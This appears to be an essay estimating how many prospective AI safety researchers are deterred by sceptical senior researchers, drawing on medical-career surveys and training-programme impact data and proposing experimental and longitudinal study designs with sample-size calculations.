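They have still changed who gets in. If the 18 deterred students were about as good as the other applicants, each would have had a 50 in 90 chance of a place, so ten of them would have got in instead of ten of the actual entrants. The field loses the difference in quality between those two groups, which may be close to nothing.

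*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) applies similar reasoning to programmes that claim credit for their alumni's jobs. A programme adds someone to the field only if that person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Likewise, a sceptic takes someone away from the field only if that person would otherwise have joined it and the employer does not find someone equally good. Most career studies address only the first condition, because the second requires asking employers whom else they would have hired.

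Deterrence matters much more if the deterred students are much better than their replacements. In a reply to Thomas-Walters, someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for training programmes, including ML4Good's, guessed that the best three participants out of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. If one of those three were deterred, the applicant ranked sixteenth would be a poor replacement. But selectors can't reliably identify the best three in advance. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, in which the two who went on to do best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

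The number of places isn't always fixed either. According to the same reply, a programme can set a standard and admit everyone who meets it, whether that is 15 people or 25. In that case, each deterred student who would have met the standard makes the group one person smaller. An unusual recruit can also create places for other people. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that his organisation, Apollo Research, would not exist without the programme. If a sceptic had deterred him before he founded Apollo, the field would have lost all of Apollo's jobs as well as one researcher.

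### Why not just ask people?

People who work in AI safety are the easiest to survey, but a survey of them would leave out the people who were deterred. In the invented cohort, it would find that half of the applicants, 36 people, had heard a sceptic and applied anyway, and it would find nobody who had been put off applying.

Asking people who chose other work avoids that mistake, but they may give whichever reason is most comfortable. For example, someone may cite a professor who called AI safety pointless rather than admit to wanting the money.

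Surveys of medical students show how much the estimate depends on the question asked. Doctors habitually disparage one another's specialties, most of all psychiatry and general practice. *BASH* (Ajaz, David and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 960 students at 13 British medical schools. Twenty-seven per cent agreed that they had changed their career option because of negative comments about the specialty they had chosen. In a large American study that the paper cites, 17 per cent said that such comments had made them alter their choice.

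Wainwright, Harris and Wainwright (2019), in *How does ‘banter’ influence trainee doctors’ choice of career?*, interviewed 24 doctors in south-west England in their second year after graduation. None said negative comments had been the main factor in their choice. A few thought the comments might have been a background influence, and one said, "I almost became intimidated out of doing surgery."

Both results can be accurate. The questionnaire offered students an explanation to agree with, and they could agree even if the comments were only one of several reasons. The interviewers let doctors describe at length how they had weighed a specialty, and people who describe a decision that way like to sound as if they made it for themselves. Both groups were also volunteers. Ajaz and colleagues relied on administrators to forward their survey and couldn't tell how many students had received it,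 so they had no response rate. Students with a grievance about such comments probably had more reason to reply.

The 27 per cent also overstates the influence of senior doctors. Students reported hearing negative comments most often from one another, with 45 per cent hearing them frequently from fellow students, 33 per cent from consultants and 20 per cent from medically qualified academics. Many of those who switched might have done so anyway. Wainwright and colleagues cite a study in which 37 per cent of doctors changed their choice of specialist training during their first two years after graduating.

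Another problem is that one person can have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a student has an offer from a trading firm that she would accept whatever her supervisor said, and a supervisor who would not let her work on AI safety even if she had no such offer. Removing either obstacle alone would change nothing, so neither counts as a cause under a strict counterfactual test. But on a questionnaire where she could tick everything that stopped her, she would tick both. Across a hundred such students, pay and supervisors would each appear to explain 100 per cent of the loss, giving a total of 200 per cent.

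People often have more than one reason for a career choice. In *Why UK medical students change career preferences*, some students described a bad experience that put them off their first choice, some a good one that drew them to another specialty, and some both. A better questionnaire would ask, for each reason, whether the student would have applied if that reason alone had been absent, then ask the same about pairs of reasons. The answers would still be guesses, but the share of students deterred by each reason would have a clear meaning.

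### What training programmes know about their own effect

Training programmes face the opposite problem of estimating how many people they brought into AI safety. They have an advantage over anyone studying sceptics because they have a list of everyone who took part, while nobody keeps a list of students who heard a professor disparage the field.

Even with a list of people to survey, the estimate can vary a great deal depending on what one assumes about those who don't reply. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor, commissioned an impact assessment from Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a forecasting and research consultancy. They surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies. Four of those who replied, or 16.7 per cent, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment work. If it had been pivotal for none of those who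 didn't reply, the share would be four out of 249, or 1.6 per cent.

Holton and Yagudin also looked up the later careers of 101 participants. Twenty-one (20.8 per cent) had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. They then excluded people whose earlier research in AI or a related field made the change less surprising, which left eight (7.9 per cent). They thought this the most reasonable figure and gave a range of 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. Arb's directors had attended the camp, although Holton carried out the investigation independently.

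Estimates of one programme's effect on the same kind of outcome ranged from 1.6 to 20.8 per cent, depending on the method and on what Holton and Yagudin assumed about participants who did not respond. Estimates of how many people sceptics deter would probably vary even more.

The organisers of an introductory alignment course in 2022 had better information because they had kept a record of the plans that applicants described. Of 342 alumni, 123 were later working about full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. Twenty of the 105 newcomers had expressed no interest in such a career beforehand. The organisers believe that most of those 20, or up to 6 per cent of all alumni, would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to enter the field, so the course may only have helped them do so sooner. A study of sceptics would need a similar record of what students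 wanted before they heard any discouragement.

Most programmes estimate their effect from what alumni say afterwards. ML4Good's alumni estimated that about half of the safety work they now do would not be happening without its training camps. In a 2024 MATS survey, which 46 per cent of alumni answered, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining those two answers makes the effect look more certain than it is. Thomas-Walters notes that 30 per cent of the alumni would have come without a stipend, and suggests that people this motivated might well have found another way in. An analysis of a later MATS survey, with 123 respondents, treats alumni's accounts as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because successful and engaged alumni are the most likely to reply.

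Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, and a test of whether they would eventually have entered anyway would miss that effect. Sceptics may likewise delay people more often than they stop them. A student who believes her sceptical professor at 21 may change her mind by 23, just as some people reapply to MATS after being rejected.

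### Counting the quiet sympathisers

If many academics privately care about AI safety but work on something else, some of them may have been deterred years ago. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from 2020, is one of the few attempts to put a number on anything close to this. Its author, a doctoral student, started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then multiplied by the share of their work that might help with the long-term problem:

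relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable, and S is the share that tries to make existing systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

The estimate is sensitive to SL. With invented values of 90 per cent for C, 10 for S, 20 for CS and 10 for SL, the relevant share is 2.8 per cent, or about 2,500 people out of 90,000. Changing SL to 2 per cent lowers that number to about 500, and changing it to 30 per cent raises it to about 7,600. Nobody knows SL to within a factor of ten. The essay warned readers not to trust the average outputs, but still argued that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least on the same order as people who work explicitly on AI safety.

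The formula also measures useful work rather than sympathy with AI safety, so it includes a professor who makes image classifiers more reliable but thinks AI safety is silly. It leaves out professors who worry about AI but work on something else, such as databases. In notes to the model, the author says he or she has several times met academics who were interested in alignment but had given no public sign of it, and that a good estimate of these "shy safety people" would be important. Similarly, 37 per cent of the medical students surveyed by Ajaz and colleagues had avoided saying which specialty they wanted, or had misled people about it, to avoid being treated differently.

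Anonymous surveys reveal many more sympathisers than public statements do. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 72 per cent of 1,580 researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. That is about 1,140 people, roughly as many as the whole AI safety field employed in 2025. But researchers can want more safety research without wanting to do it themselves.

Sceptics may also be less willing to take part in such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in an earlier AI Impacts survey and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". One commenter on that survey thought the resulting bias was probably modest, because response rates differed by a factor of only about 1.5 even between the groups that differed most, such as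 junior and senior authors. If people who wanted more safety research were 1.5 times as likely as others to reply in 2024, the true share who wanted it would be about 63 per cent instead of 72.

The respondents also include many who could not supervise anyone. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research in AI Impacts' data. The overall share would therefore overestimate how many professors would welcome a safety student.

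A list experiment could give a better estimate of opinions people won't admit. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a fifth, such as "I would work on AI safety if it did not hurt my career". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20 per cent of people agree with the fifth statement, without anyone having revealed their own opinion. The method is imprecise. If people's counts typically vary by about one, estimating the share to within 10 percentage points takes about 770 people in each half, so AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents would have been just enough. Even then, the result would include people who avoid the subject because of pay or reputation and have never met a sceptic.

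### An experiment with real applications

Random assignment would solve the problem that students choose their supervisors. Researchers would recruit students who say they are interested in AI safety, show a random half of them a real statement by a senior sceptic and the other half one by a senior supporter, then check with the training programmes who applied. Any difference in application rates too large to be luck must then come from the statements.

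It would take a lot of students. If 9 per cent of one group would apply and 6 per cent of the other, the number needed in each group is

7.85 × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,200

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The terms in brackets measure how much each group's result varies by chance. About 108 people would apply in one group and 72 in the other.

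Detecting smaller effects requires much larger groups. If the rates were 7.5 and 6 per cent, as in the version of the invented cohort where half the gap had another cause, each group would need about 4,400 people. If students applied at a tenth of the original rates, 0.9 and 0.6 per cent, each would need about 13,000. The large groups needed at low application rates are a good reason to recruit students who are already interested. These are also the right people to study, since nobody can deter a student who was never inclined to enter the field.

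Students talk to one another, so researchers may need to give everyone in a class the same statement. The study would then need more students, because classmates resemble each other and each extra one adds less information. With classes of 30 and a modest correlation of 0.02 between classmates, the number needed per group rises from 1,200 to about 1,900.

The same design could separate deterrence from persuasion. One group would read a sceptic's argument with his name on it, another would read the same argument without his name, and a third would read only that he thinks the subject is a waste of time. Students are deferring to him if his bare opinion puts them off as much as the full argument does, but not if the argument puts them off just as much without his name. With a comparison group and 1,200 students in each group, the experiment would need 4,800 students.

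In the discussion of Thomas-Walters' audit, one person suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they were doing now. At that rate, paying 2,400 students would cost $120,000 and paying 4,800 would cost $240,000, excluding salaries. Thomas-Walters puts spending on AI safety talent programmes so far at $70 million or more, so the field could afford it.

The ethics seem manageable, because the experiment would not take a place away from anyone, unlike choosing MATS fellows by lottery. Kidd opposes such a lottery because mentors want to pick their own fellows and he thinks there is too little time to waste a cohort. However, in this experiment, students who saw only the sceptical statement might miss a deadline because of it, so the researchers should tell participants beforehand that they will see one side first, and show them the other side before applications close. That would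 weaken the effect they want to measure. Comparing a supportive statement with an unrelated one would avoid this problem, though encouragement and discouragement may not be equally powerful.

The experiment would also test only brief exposure to scepticism. Participants would read two paragraphs by Yann LeCun on a screen, whereas a student may hear the same view every week from the supervisor who will write their references. A result close to zero would show that a stranger's remarks have little effect, but it would not measure a supervisor's influence.

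### Supervisors who change their minds

Researchers could get closer to the influence that students actually encounter by studying supervisors who change their minds. If a professor who used to dismiss AI safety began to take it seriously, researchers could compare the dissertation topics and first jobs of students who finished just before the change with those of students who finished just after. They could then make the same comparison for colleagues in the department whose views stayed the same, because a general rise in interest, such as one caused by ChatGPT, should also appear among those colleagues' students.

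The comparison should include only students who joined the professor before the change. Later students may have come because of it, so counting them would confuse attracting students with influencing them. The students may also have changed the professor's mind, so the comparison needs to account for the order of events.

Enough such professors would be hard to find, because few well-known sceptics have changed their minds in public. The researchers would have to identify the rest from lectures, signatures on open letters and interviews. If each professor has four students finishing a year, and the study covers the three years before and after the change of mind, 100 professors would supply 1,200 students before and 1,200 after. With ten professors, the study would detect only very large effects. It would also miss anyone who gave up on AI safety before starting a doctorate. One or two people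 could probably do the study in a year from public records at little cost.

### Following people for years

The third design is to choose a group of students before anyone has discouraged them and follow them for a decade. One university could ask every new mathematics and computer science student about their plans, ask them each year what they had heard about AI safety and from whom, and then record where they went. Shu's work on MIT graduates shows that public profiles are good enough to find out where people work. The main expense would be getting students to keep answering questions.

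If 10 per cent of a university's 1,000 new students each year were interested in AI safety, it could recruit only 100 a year. It would need 24 years to reach the 2,400 that the experiment requires, even if exactly half of them met a sceptic. Twelve such universities could do it in two years. Researchers would still have to wait for the students to graduate, and students who met a sceptic might differ from the others in ways that nobody had recorded.

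Olympiad medallists are an even smaller group. Ten years of gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad would be several hundred people, too few to detect a difference of three percentage points. But interviewers could talk to all of them and find out how many considered AI safety and what they did instead. If the field's success depends on a handful of exceptional people, careful accounts from 300 medallists may be more useful than an average over thousands of ordinary applicants.

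Thomas-Walters proposes a quicker method for training programmes: comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it to see who is working in AI safety 18 months later. The programmes already hold the scores, though they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using them. The comparison would show how rejection affects applicants' careers and would help to separate people who were turned away from people who were deterred. It can't measure the effect of sceptics on people who never applied.

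### What range is defensible?

The fraction deterred is above zero, since one alignment researcher has written that they met far too many people who were too scared to apply for any technical research post after a single bad encounter with a leading researcher at a conference. This fits poorly with 80,000 Hours' impression that people rarely give up after one bad experience. It also suggests that some of the researchers who deter people may be prominent within AI safety.

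The figures for medical students can be used to make a rough upper estimate. Almost all the British students had heard negative comments about specialties, and 27 per cent said they had changed course because of them. If 60 per cent of students inclined towards AI safety hear comparable comments and change course at the same rate, about 16 per cent of those inclined towards the field would be deterred, or 10 per cent using the American figure. If half of those would have changed course anyway, the estimates fall to 8 and 5 per cent. The 60 per cent and the half are both invented, and an AI student considering an unusual field may react quite differently from a medical student choosing between two respectable specialties.

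Existing data cannot rule out that sceptical senior researchers deter as few as 1 per cent of would-be applicants, or as many as 25 per cent. The figure seems more likely to be below 10 per cent than above it, because medical students constantly hear this kind of talk from people they work beside, while only 17 per cent of the AI researchers in Field's survey agreed that safety work often wastes time. The percentage reduction in people entering the field must be smaller still while programmes have many more good applicants than places.
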